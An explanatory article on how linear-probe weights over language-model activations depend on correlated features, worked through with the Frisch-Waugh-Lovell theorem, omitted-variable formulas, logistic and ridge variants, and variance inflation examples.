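# Partial and marginal coefficients in linear probes: what the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem explains about correlated features

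## What does a probe weight measure when features are correlated?

A linear probe predicts a concept, such as whether a sentence is true, from a weighted sum of features of a neural network's internal activity. Researchers often read the weights as a map of how the network represents the concept. This is fairly safe when the features vary independently of one another, but in neural networks they rarely do. When features are correlated, each weight measures only what its feature adds to all the others. A feature can therefore have a small weight even if it follows the concept closely, or a large weight even if it is unrelated to the concept. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem, an old result about regression, describes exactly how the weights depend on these correlations, but it is harder to say how much of the trouble with probe weights the theorem explains.

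### Activations and probes

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or word fragment in the input. In LLaMA3-8B, a small open model, an activation has 4,096 entries, or coordinates. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) gave that model about 45,000 true and false statements, one at a time, and kept the layer-12 activation over the full stop at the end of each. One training example for a probe is an activation paired with a concept label, here "true" or "false", which comes from outside the model.

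The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds everything up:

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b

Here h is the activation, w is the weight vector and b is a constant. A feature is any number used as a predictor in such a sum. It may be a raw coordinate, as above, or a quantity computed from the coordinates, such as the activation's projection onto a chosen direction.

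Training a probe means choosing w and b so that the scores match the labels, while the network stays fixed. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, use the usual method, logistic regression. They put the score through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1, and minimise the mismatch between probabilities and labels plus a ridge penalty on the sum of squared weights. They test on unseen questions by splitting the questions into five parts and scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four.

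Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings. Alain and Bengio introduced the name "linear classifier probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Much of the early interest was in accuracy, since a successful probe shows that the representation contains the information in some form.

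Researchers became interested in the weights of linear probes because the weight vector w has as many entries as the activation, so it is itself a direction in activation space. A successful probe therefore seems to have located the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a linear probe as localising a concept as a vector. One can measure how strongly the concept is present along this direction, or intervene by changing the activation along it (*Do You CARE to Generalize?*, 2026). *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025) uses the coefficients of a logistic regression as the concept vector.

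The difference of means is a simpler way to get a direction than training a probe. It is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that probes built this way generalised about as well as those from other methods. Unlike the entries in a trained probe's weight vector w, which each depend on all 4,096 coordinates, each entry in a difference of means depends only on its own coordinate.

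### Marginal and partial coefficients

Used-car prices show the same contrast with only two features. *Chapter 10 Total and Partial Change*, from a statistics textbook, fits a straight line to the prices of used Honda Accords and finds that the price falls by about 10 cents per mile driven. That slope is a marginal coefficient, which comes from regressing the target on one feature alone. But cars with more miles also tend to be older. When age is added to the regression, the slope on mileage shrinks to 7.7 cents per mile, and each year of age lowers the predicted price by a further $538. The 7.7 cents is a partial coefficient, the slope on one feature when the others are in the same regression.

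Both numbers are correct. We can use the 10 cents to guess a car's price from the odometer alone, but we need the 7.7 cents to work out what an extra trip costs, because the car ages whether or not it makes the trip.

The textbook describes the smaller figure as the effect of mileage with age held constant. Hoaglin (2016), in *Regressions are commonly misinterpreted*, objects to that phrase because in most datasets nobody held anything constant. Hoaglin prefers to say that the coefficient adjusts for simultaneous linear change in the other predictors, in the data at hand. The distinction matters for probes because few sentences, if any, would change one coordinate of an activation and leave the other 4,095 unchanged.

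Hoaglin also points out that the definition of a partial coefficient includes the other predictors in the regression. Suppose 2x + 5t fits some data well. Replacing the predictor t with x + t gives the same fit, now written as −3x + 5(x + t), but changes the coefficient on x from 2 to −3. A description of "the weight on x" is therefore incomplete unless it lists the other predictors.

Now take a probe for truth. Imagine 100 training sentences in which truth and positive sentiment tend to occur together: 40 are true and positive ("Penicillin saves lives"), 40 are false and negative ("Vaccines cause blindness"), and there are only 10 each of the true-negative and false-positive kinds. Sentiment is then a nuisance concept, one that goes along with the target but that the probe is not meant to measure. Code both concepts as +1 and −1 and give the probe two features. One matches sentiment perfectly.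 The other follows truth but has the wrong sign in one sentence out of ten, whatever the sentiment. Least squares gives these slopes for predicting truth:

| Feature | Alone (marginal) | Together (partial) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth feature, right 90% of the time | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Sentiment feature | 0.60 | 0.28 |

The sentiment feature's marginal coefficient is 0.60 because of how the sentences were chosen. Its partial coefficient, 0.28, measures what sentiment adds once the truth feature is included, and it is above zero only because the truth feature makes errors that sentiment helps correct. If the truth feature were perfect, sentiment's partial coefficient would be exactly 0, but its marginal coefficient would still be 0.60. With 25 sentences of each kind, both of sentiment's coefficients would be 0.

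This dataset is made up, but real datasets also contain correlated features. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the truth of a statement and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to its text. For statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", the correlation was 0.85. For the same statements with "not" inserted, it was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe trained only on the plain statements could therefore put weight on the text's probability.

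(The literature on Shapley values, a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, uses "marginal" differently: there a marginal contribution is what a feature adds to a set of others, which is closer in spirit to the partial coefficient here.)

### Three regressions that look alike

People say "correlated features" about at least three different regressions, and the phrase does not mean the same thing in each.

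The ordinary probe is a decoding regression, which predicts a concept label from activation coordinates. Correlation here means that these coordinates rise and fall together across inputs. Topic, sentence length, style and other properties can each shift many coordinates at once, so the coordinates would be correlated even if the researcher had labelled only one concept.

Other work uses named features instead of raw coordinates. The most common source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions, using only a few of its many units at a time. These units, called latents, often have a recognisable meaning, and one can regress a label or some output of the model on them. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) comes close to this by relating features from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder that spans several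 layers) to a probe's classification margin. For sentiment, the most informative feature fired almost identically on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment. Named features are correlated when they tend to be active on the same inputs, perhaps because the text contains both things or because two latents have learned overlapping versions of one thing.

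*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model built so that every output is a linear function of concept activations. The weights on those concepts are part of the model's computation rather than an outside estimate of it, but correlated concepts can still make a single weight hard to interpret.

An encoding regression runs the other way and predicts activations from concept labels. Bürger and colleagues fit one by least squares:

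activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The coefficients t_G and t_P are vectors of 4,096 numbers each. t_G points from false to true in every statement, while t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The correlation is now between labels in the dataset, so a researcher can create or avoid it.

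In a dataset of only affirmative statements, p is always +1, so τ and τp are identical and regression can recover only the sum of the two directions, t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the relevant direction is t_G − t_P. Bürger and colleagues use this to explain why truth probes trained on affirmative statements had failed on negated ones. If the dataset has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, and equal numbers of true and false statements within each group, τ and τp are uncorrelated and least squares can estimate the two directions separately.

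When a single label is coded 0 or 1, the least-squares slope of each coordinate on the label is the mean with the concept present minus the mean with it absent. The difference of means is therefore the marginal coefficient of an encoding regression, while a probe weight is a partial coefficient of a decoding regression. (Neuroimaging researchers call the first kind of vector a pattern and the second a filter.) The encoding regression predicts each coordinate from the label alone, while the decoding regression predicts the label from all the coordinates together, so the two vectors need not agree.

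Correlation between labels is therefore only one of many sources of correlation between coordinates. If true sentences are mostly positive, coordinates that respond to truth will tend to vary with coordinates that respond to sentiment. Balancing truth against sentiment perfectly removes the correlation between those labels, but the coordinates may remain nearly as correlated as before.

Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup (2017), in *The right tool for the right question*, use a neuroimaging example to show how much the answers can differ. In it, image brightness drives four measures of brain activity, V, D, C and T. Regressing each measure on brightness gives slopes of 1, −2, 1 and 2. Regressing brightness on all four together gives weights of 1/2, 0, 0 and 0, because the other three add nothing once V is included. Without V, the weights on D, C and T become −1/7, −1/7 and 1/7. C therefore has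 a positive slope on brightness, zero weight in the decoder that includes V and a negative weight in the one that doesn't, and all three coefficients are correct.

An encoding regression with several correlated labels also has partial coefficients, with all the same difficulties as a probe's weights. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) warns that, whichever way the regression runs, the weight on one predictor depends on what else the model includes.

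### Four complaints about weights

People discussing probe weights tend to conflate four complaints that should be treated separately, because a fix for one may do nothing for another.

A probe's weight vector w can change direction when the probe is retrained on different sentences of the same kind. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) split the topics into halves twenty times and compared the directions estimated from each half. In one English case, the agreement between halves was 0.858 for differences of means and 0.516 for probe weights, where 1 would be perfect. The comparison used one choice of layer and one penalty strength, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other set-ups. It also doesn't show that correlation between features caused the gap.

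A weight can also be stable and still mislead. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup computed their −1/7 for an infinite amount of data, so it has no sampling error, but it is still wrong to conclude from it that C falls with brightness. Something similar can happen to a whole probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on cases where truth conflicted with a concept it usually accompanies: the likelihood of the text, the beliefs of a role-played character, or compliance with instructions. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests. These results concern probe scores, not individual weights, but they suggest that more training data of the same kind would not have helped.

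The data may also fail to determine the weights uniquely. One of the datasets in *Truth is Universal* has 354 statements about Spanish words, and an activation has 4,096 coordinates. There are then at least 3,742 independent directions that one could add to w, in any amount, without changing the score of any training statement. Something other than the data, usually the ridge penalty, has to determine which of these solutions the probe uses. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a looser example. Logistic regression, the difference of means, and the difference of means corrected for correlated coordinates all separated the same two classes cleanly, yet the average cosine similarity between their directions ranged from 0.02 to 0.30 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Part of that disagreement arises because the three methods optimise different things, but good separation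 was clearly not enough to single out one direction.

Even a weight that is stable, unique and correctly interpreted doesn't show whether the network uses the feature. The probe is trained separately from the network, and Belinkov notes that the probe's success doesn't establish whether the property plays any part in the network's predictions. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property.

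One has to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information a probe finds. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating probes only as a source of hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept, and confirming those hypotheses with interventions or other methods.

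## What does the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem say, and does it hold for the probes people train?

In the used-car example, the slope of price on mileage shrank from 10 cents to 7.7 cents per mile when we added age to the regression. We can get the same slope without using mileage and age together to predict price. First, we fit a straight line that predicts mileage from age, and subtract each car's predicted mileage from its actual mileage. The difference is the car's surplus mileage, the miles it has beyond what its age would suggest. Regressing price on surplus mileage alone then gives exactly the same slope, 7.7 cents per mile.

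The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem applies to least-squares fits with any number of features. The weight on a feature x₁ equals the slope of the target y on the residual r₁, which is what remains of x₁ after we subtract its best linear prediction based on the other features. If we fit a least-squares probe to the 4,096 coordinates of a LLaMA3-8B activation, the weight on each coordinate therefore depends only on the part of that coordinate that the other 4,095 cannot linearly predict.

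### Proof by projection

We can represent each feature as a list of values, one per training example, and centre the list by subtracting its average from every entry. For two lists u and v, u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The lists are orthogonal when u·v = 0, which for centred lists means that they are uncorrelated.

Least squares splits the target into a fitted part and an error:

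y = w₁x₁ + (a weighted sum of the other features) + e

The error e is orthogonal to every feature, since otherwise a small change to some weight would make the squared error smaller. Predicting x₁ from the other features splits it in the same way:

x₁ = (a weighted sum of the other features) + r₁

Geometrically, the weighted sum is the projection of x₁ onto the span of the other features, and r₁ is the part of x₁ orthogonal to that span.

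Now multiply both sides of the first equation by r₁. The other features drop out because r₁ is orthogonal to them. The error drops out too, because r₁ is itself a combination of features. This leaves r₁·y = w₁(r₁·x₁). By the second equation r₁·x₁ is the same as r₁·r₁, so

w₁ = (r₁·y) / (r₁·r₁)

This is the ordinary formula for the slope of y on r₁ alone. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) gives the argument in matrix form, which covers the weights on a block of features at once.

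Many statements of the theorem also residualise y. This is optional, because the part of y that the other features predict is orthogonal to r₁ and adds nothing to r₁·y. We do have to residualise x₁, because if we regressed the residualised y on the raw x₁, the numerator would stay the same but the denominator would increase from r₁·r₁ to x₁·x₁. The slope would then be w₁(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance of x₁ that the other features predict. With an R² of 0.81, the slope would be only 19% of the correct weight.

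Leaving y alone does change other outputs of the regression. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) measures how well the representations of neural networks that model molecules predict an electronic property, the HOMO-LUMO gap, beyond what follows from a molecule's composition. The main analysis residualises only the representation, and a check residualises the property as well. The scores rose substantially in the check, to 0.83 for the best model, because removing the variance due to composition shrank the denominator of the score. Only two neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking.

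Ding (2020), in *The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors*, shows that only the version with both residuals reproduces the standard errors of the full regression. Even then, the usual formula needs a correction for the number of features used in the residualising. With 5,000 training sentences and 4,096 coordinates, the uncorrected variance of a weight would be too small by a factor of about 5.5.

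The proof divides by r₁·r₁, so r₁ must not be zero. For all the weights together, *A Duality of the F Distribution* (2026) requires that no feature be an exact linear combination of the others and that there be at least as many examples as features. The 354 statements about Spanish words are far too few for 4,096 features. The other 4,095 features will normally predict any given feature perfectly, so every residual is a list of zeros and the formula gives 0/0.

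### From Yule to Lovell

*George Udny Yule and the Interpretation of Regression Betas* (Corielli, 2025) traces the theorem, which is older than its name, to the British statistician Udny Yule, who was studying whether the way parishes gave relief to the poor affected the number of paupers. In 1899 Yule described a coefficient as the change due to one factor with the others "kept constant", but he could not yet say exactly what that meant for data in which nothing had been constant. In 1907 he proved, "without any reference to the form of the frequency distribution", that a partial coefficient is an ordinary slope between the two residuals, which anyone can compute.

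An 1896 example from Karl Pearson shows why this was needed. Pearson imagined that mothers with artistic sense tend to marry men of strong physique, and that a father's physique is unrelated to his son's artistic sense. In a regression of the son's artistic sense on the mother's artistic sense and the father's physique, the father's physique still gets a negative coefficient. Pearson concluded that a strong father reduces the artistic sense a son inherits from his mother. Corielli uses the theorem to give a plainer reading, in which the negative term subtracts the part of the mother's artistic sense that the father's physique predicts.

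Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh published their version in 1933. Economists disagreed about whether to remove the time trend from each data series before a regression or include time as a predictor. Frisch and Waugh proved that both methods give the same coefficients. They did not cite Yule, whose textbook was standard by then. Michael Lovell extended the result from time trends to arbitrary sets of predictors in 1963. In *The Yule-Frisch-Waugh-Lovell Theorem*, Basu (2023) proposes adding Yule's name.

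Corielli also contrasts Yule's problem with the older use of least squares in astronomy. When Gauss fitted orbits, Kepler's laws already gave the coefficients a meaning. Yule had no such theory, so any meaning had to come from the fitting procedure. Researchers who interpret probe weights mostly lack such a theory too.

### The link between the two coefficients

A short formula connects the marginal coefficient of a feature with its partial coefficient. Take two features and start from the joint fit, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + e. Regress each term on x₁ alone. The slope of x₁ on itself is 1, and the slope of e on x₁ is 0 because they are orthogonal. So

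marginal slope of x₁ = w₁ + (slope of x₂ on x₁) × w₂

Statisticians call this the omitted-variable formula, or Cochran's formula. When we leave x₂ out, the coefficient on x₁ also includes the part of x₂'s contribution that x₁ predicts. The two coefficients on x₁ are equal only if x₂ has zero weight in the joint fit or x₁ does not predict x₂.

In the example with 100 sentences, the sentiment feature has a marginal coefficient of 0.60 and a partial coefficient of 0.28. The slope of the truth feature on the sentiment feature is 0.48, and the truth feature's partial coefficient is 0.67. The formula gives 0.28 + 0.48 × 0.67 = 0.60, which matches the marginal coefficient.

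Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and y = x₁ + noise, where the noise is unrelated to either feature. The marginal slopes are 1 for x₁ and 0.9 for x₂, which predicts y only because it is correlated with x₁. To get the partial slope of x₂, we first residualise it on x₁, which gives x₂ − 0.9x₁. This residual is uncorrelated with x₁ and therefore with y, so the partial slope is 0. The residual of x₁ is x₁ − 0.9x₂. Its variance and its covariance with y are both 0.19, so the partial slope of x₁ is 1.

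One can also run the formula backwards. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, Corielli's general expression reduces to

w₁ = (marginal slope of x₁ − ρ × marginal slope of x₂) / (1 − ρ²)

and the same with the features exchanged for w₂. With ρ = 0.9 the denominator is 0.19, so small differences between marginal slopes correspond to large differences between partial ones:

| Target, apart from noise | Marginal slopes of x₁ and x₂ | Partial slopes of x₁ and x₂ |
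|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.00 and 0.90 | 1 and 0 |
| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | 0.95 and 0.95 | ½ and ½ |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.10 and 0.80 | 2 and −1 |

Between the top and bottom rows, each marginal slope changes by 0.1 and each partial slope changes by 1. This alone doesn't show that partial slopes must be unstable.

### Only algebra

The table compares three different targets. It does not tell us how much the slopes would move between two samples with the same target, which depends on the noise and on the number of examples. The theorem contains neither. It is exact for any list of numbers, including labels that come from coin flips, and in that case it correctly describes weights that are nothing but noise. Any claim about sampling variation needs an added assumption about how the data arise. (The theorem also holds for an entire population, with variances and covariances in place of sums over a sample; *A First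 Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives both versions for a single predictor.)

The theorem assumes no causal structure either. The slopes of 1 and 0 in the running example might arise because x₁ causes y or, with suitable amounts of noise, because y causes x₁ and x₁ causes x₂. The second explanation is more accurate for truth probes, since the content of a sentence affects the activation and the activation does not make the sentence true. Because the theorem is only algebra, Ding shares Hoaglin's reservation about saying that the other features are held constant.

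Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, apply the theorem to activations in a small transformer that they trained on an artificial language. Each sentence is generated from a tree. The symbol at the top splits into a pair of symbols by fixed rules, each of those splits again, and after five rounds there are 32 visible symbols and 31 hidden ones above them. They run an encoding regression of each activation on all 63 symbols together. Each symbol's coefficients adjust for the other 62, so Hoaglin's point that a partial coefficient depends on the other predictors applies here too.

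The activation at the first position can depend only on the first visible symbol. That symbol is correlated with its hidden parent, so a probe can predict the parent from the activation better than chance. In the joint encoding regression, the parent's coefficient is exactly zero because the parent's residual is orthogonal to any function of the first symbol alone. Elsewhere in the network, probes recovered 11–23% of a parent's variance wherever the activation encoded that parent's children.

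Cagnetta and Acevedo present this property as the difference between their regression and a linear probe. The theorem also holds for a least-squares probe, but there the "other features" are the remaining coordinates of the activation, not the other 62 symbols. A probe for truth adjusts each coordinate for the other 4,095 coordinates and does not adjust truth for sentiment.

### Least-squares probes and discriminant analysis

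The theorem is about least squares, which is not the obvious choice for the yes-or-no labels that most probes predict. But linear discriminant analysis, a common method for such labels, is equivalent to least squares. It corrects the difference of means d for correlated coordinates by multiplying it by the inverse of W, the covariance matrix of the activations within a class.

To see the equivalence, take equally many examples with and without the concept, and code the labels as +1 and −1. The covariance between the activation and the label is then ½d. The total covariance of the activations is W plus a contribution from the gap between the classes, ¼ddᵀ. The least-squares weights satisfy

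(W + ¼ddᵀ)w = ½d

But dᵀw is a single number, so the second term on the left is only a multiple of d. Moving it to the right gives Ww = cd for some positive number c, and therefore w = cW⁻¹d. This is the discriminant direction, up to a scale factor that affects neither the direction nor, with the threshold at zero, the classification. (With unequal classes the direction is still the same, but the threshold shifts.)

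The theorem holds exactly for discriminant analysis, up to a scale factor shared by all the weights. Each weight is half the difference between the class means of the residualised coordinate, divided by that residual's variance. The plain difference of means uses the raw coordinates and does not divide by a variance.

### Logistic probes

Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, has no formula that gives the weights directly, so software approaches them step by step. Each step solves a weighted least-squares problem, as *ppmlhdfe* (2019) explains for generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. For a logistic probe, this problem weights each example by p(1 − p), where p is its predicted probability, and the target is the current score plus (label − p)/(p(1 − p)). The software then updates the probabilities and repeats until they stop changing.

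At convergence, the logistic probe's coefficients are exactly those of that last least-squares problem, so a weighted version of the theorem holds. We residualise x₁ on the other features, weighting each example by p(1 − p), then regress the adjusted target on the residual with the same weights. Stammann (2017), in *Fast and Feasible Estimation of Generalized Linear Models*, uses this to fit economic models with very many indicator variables, partialling out the indicators again at each step.

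Because p comes from the full fit, we cannot residualise a coordinate once, train a logistic probe on the residual alone and expect to recover the original weight. An example with p = 0.5 is weighted by 0.25, and one with p = 0.99 by only about 0.01. The correlations that matter are therefore mostly those among sentences near the decision boundary, which may differ from those in the whole dataset.

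The omitted-variable formula holds less well for logistic regression. Dropping a feature that is uncorrelated with x₁ doesn't change the weight on x₁ in least squares, but it does in logistic regression. *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) gives an example in which the feature of interest adds 1 to the log-odds (the score before the sigmoid) in each of two equally large groups. In one group this raises the log-odds from −1.5 to −0.5, and the probability from 0.18 to 0.38. In the other it raises the log-odds from 0.5 to 1.5, and the probability from 0.62 to 0.82. If we ignore the groups, the average probability goes from 0.40 to 0.60, a rise of only 0.79 in log-odds, so the weight falls from 1 to 0.79 even though the groups are unrelated to the feature.

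This happens because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. An omitted feature spreads examples along the curve, so the average slope across them is smaller than the slope in the middle. *Making apples from oranges* stresses that the change occurs at any sample size, even without confounding.

A stronger omitted feature has a larger effect. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) estimates such effects by approximating the sigmoid with the normal cumulative distribution function. Under the same approximation, omitting an independent, normally distributed term with standard deviation s multiplies a weight by 1/√(1 + 0.35s²). For s = 2, a true weight of 1 falls to about 0.65. Numerical integration gives 0.61 when x₁ is normal with variance 1.

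The omitted-variable formula has replacements in special cases. *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (2018) derives one for binary covariates and notes that generalising beyond linear regression seems difficult.

How much this matters for probes depends on how the weights are used. If the omitted term is independent of all the remaining features, their weights shrink by roughly the same factor, so the probe's direction hardly changes and cosine similarity would not reveal the shrinkage. But comparing the raw size of a weight in two probes with different feature sets could be badly misleading, even if no features are correlated.

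The ordinary theorem can also describe a logistic probe's direction when the activations in each class are normally distributed with the same covariance W. The true log-odds are then linear with weights W⁻¹d, so with enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis and least squares. Real activations are not exactly normal, so the match will be approximate at best.

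### Ridge penalties

Probes on thousands of coordinates usually also have a ridge penalty. The theorem still holds if the penalty applies only to the feature of interest. As *lassopack* (2019) explains, leaving some features unpenalised is numerically equivalent to partialling them out first and fitting the penalised regression on the residuals. For example, if the constant b has no penalty, we can subtract every feature's average beforehand without changing the weights.

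But people normally train probes with a penalty on the weights of all coordinates. If we add λ times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error in the running example, with λ = 0.1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.225 instead of 1 and 0.

To derive the first of these through residuals, we have to predict x₁ from x₂ under the same penalty. The slope of that prediction is 0.9/1.1 = 0.82 rather than 0.9, so it removes too little, and the residual r = x₁ − 0.82x₂ is still correlated with x₂. An ordinary projection is idempotent, meaning that a second application changes nothing. This shrunken version isn't, and a second pass would remove more of x₂. The step r₁·x₁ = r₁·r₁ in the proof therefore fails. For n examples the correct formula is

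w₁ = (r·y) / (r·x₁ + nλ)

which gives 0.264/0.364 = 0.725. Regressing the shrunken residual of y on the shrunken residual of x₁, with the same penalty, gives 0.66. Using ordinary residuals and penalising only the final slope also gives about 0.66. Neither recipe reproduces the probe.

The ridge weights are not quite partial coefficients, then, and they are not marginal ones either. Their ratio shows where they lie:

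| Penalty λ | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ | Second weight ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

As λ grows, the ratio approaches 0.9, the ratio of the marginal slopes. For a yes-or-no label, the direction of the least-squares probe approaches that of the difference of means. The penalty strength determines how much the probe adjusts each coordinate for the others, so two research groups that train the same kind of linear probe with different penalties may be measuring noticeably different things.

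The theorem holds exactly for ridge regression if we add one artificial example per feature to the dataset. In each example, that feature equals √(nλ) and everything else, including the target and the constant, is zero. The squared errors on these examples add up to the ridge penalty, so ordinary least squares on the enlarged dataset gives the ridge weights. This works even for the 354 Spanish statements, because the artificial examples make the solution unique. They also lower the correlation between features, from 0.90 to 0.82 in the running example with λ = 0.1 (without re-centring the data).

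Probes like those of Mehrafarin and Konstas combine the logistic loss with the ridge penalty. Each of their weights is still a partial coefficient, but in a modified dataset where sentences that the probe classifies confidently count very little and there is an added artificial example for every coordinate.

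## Why do weights on correlated features change from one fit to the next?

Retraining a probe on different examples can change its weights considerably. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes on five overlapping sets of questions and compared the two least similar weight vectors. The median cosine similarity of these pairs was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for differences of means. The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem can explain this only if we add an assumption about noise.

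### The variance of a weight

Suppose each label is the sum of a part that depends on the example's features and a noise term with mean zero and standard deviation σ, uncorrelated between examples. Keep the features fixed and imagine drawing the noise many times. By the theorem, the weight on feature j is always

w_j = (r_j·y) / (r_j·r_j)

where r_j is the feature's residual on the others. Only y changes between draws. The noise in r_j·y is a sum of n independent-looking terms, each multiplied by one entry of r_j, so its variance is σ²(r_j·r_j). Dividing by the square of the denominator leaves σ²/(r_j·r_j). If the feature has variance s_j² and the others predict a share R_j² of it, then r_j·r_j = n·s_j²·(1 − R_j²), and therefore

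Var(w_j) = σ² / (n · s_j² · (1 − R_j²))

The formula's denominator, the feature's unique variation, comes from the theorem, and the rest comes from the noise model. Ding derives the formula this way and notes that the systematic part of the label may be any function of the features, linear or not. The factor 1/(1 − R_j²) is called the variance inflation factor.

In the running example, x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and y = x₁ + noise. With n = 200 examples and noise of standard deviation 1, the formula gives:

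| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of each weight | Examples needed to match uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.08 | 267 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.16 | 1,053 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.50 | 10,050 |

A correlation of 0.5 increases the standard errors of the estimated weights only slightly. At 0.99, when the true weights are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, each estimate has a standard error of 0.50. If the noise is normal, x₂ then gets the larger weight in about one sample out of six.

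The inflation factor can overstate how much adding a feature raises the estimated variance of another feature's weight, since the new feature may also explain some of what had looked like noise. In the earlier example with 100 sentences, the truth and sentiment features have a correlation of 0.48, so the factor is 1.30. But adding sentiment to the regression also reduces the unexplained variance from 0.36 to 0.30, so the estimated variance of the truth feature's weight rises by only about 9%. Ding points out that the estimated variance can also fall.

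The formula also holds the features fixed, but retraining a probe on new sentences changes the activations too. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, split the total variance of the weights into the average of the formula above and a term for how much the expected weights vary as the features change. The second term is never negative, so the average is a lower bound on the total variance. The second term is zero if the systematic part of the label is linear in the features.

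For truth probes, that added term may matter more than the noise. A sentence always has the same label, so if its activation determines the label, there is no noise in the sense above. The variation between samples then comes from the error of the best linear fit. With many examples, the formula is still roughly right if σ² stands for the variance of this error, provided the errors are not unusually large or small where r_j is large.

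### Stable sums and unstable splits

When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the errors in their weights have a correlation of −0.9, so a sample that makes w₁ too high usually makes w₂ too low.

We can see why by replacing the features with their scaled sum, (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and their scaled difference, (x₁ − x₂)/√2. These are projections onto the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix, so they are uncorrelated. Their variances are the eigenvalues, 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for the sum and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the difference. On these new features, the same probe has weights (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Because the new features are uncorrelated, the variance of each weight needs no inflation factor and is σ²/(n × eigenvalue). The standard deviation is 0.05 for the scaled sum of the weights and 0.22 for the scaled difference. At a correlation of 0.99, the first is still 0.05 but the second is 0.71.

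The data therefore determine the total weight on the pair quite precisely, but not how that weight is split between the two features. This uncertainty barely affects predictions, because the features nearly always rise and fall together. At any correlation, the noise in the weights changes predictions on the training examples by 0.1 (root mean square), compared with noise of 1 in the labels.

But that average covers only inputs with the same correlation. The prediction's standard deviation from sample to sample is 0.07 for an input with x₁ = x₂ = 1, but 0.32 for one with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. A truth probe with an unstable split of weight could look reliable on sentences like its training data and still give erratic scores on sentences where truth doesn't match the feature it usually correlates with.

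Sharma and colleagues describe this effect for any number of features. Moving the weight vector away from the least-squares solution along an eigenvector raises the mean squared error by the eigenvalue times the squared distance. They call the directions with small eigenvalues "soft modes", by analogy with a physical system that is easy to deform in some ways and stiff in others. In the running example, changing the weights from 1 and 0 to ½ and ½ adds only 0.05 to a mean squared error of about 1. Moving the same distance in the direction of the sum, to 1½ and ½, adds 0.95.

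### Weights that alternate in sign

Sharma and colleagues tested this account on two physics datasets. The first has 21,263 superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the temperature below which each material loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the compound and ten statistical summaries (such as the mean, geometric mean and range) of each of eight atomic properties. The second has 40,000 particles from a simulated glass-forming liquid, and the task is to predict how far each particle moves. Its 60 features are six local quantities, such as density and energy, each averaged over ten length scales. Many features in both datasets are nearly copies of one another.

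They first fitted least squares to 500 bootstrap samples (random draws from the data with replacement), using ten examples per feature. The standard deviations of the weights were often at least as large as the average weights. With 200 examples per feature, the averages hardly changed, but the standard deviations were much smaller. The models also generalised well, explaining 73.8% of the variance in the training data and 73.5% in the test data for the superconductors, and 74.1% and 73.9% for the particles.

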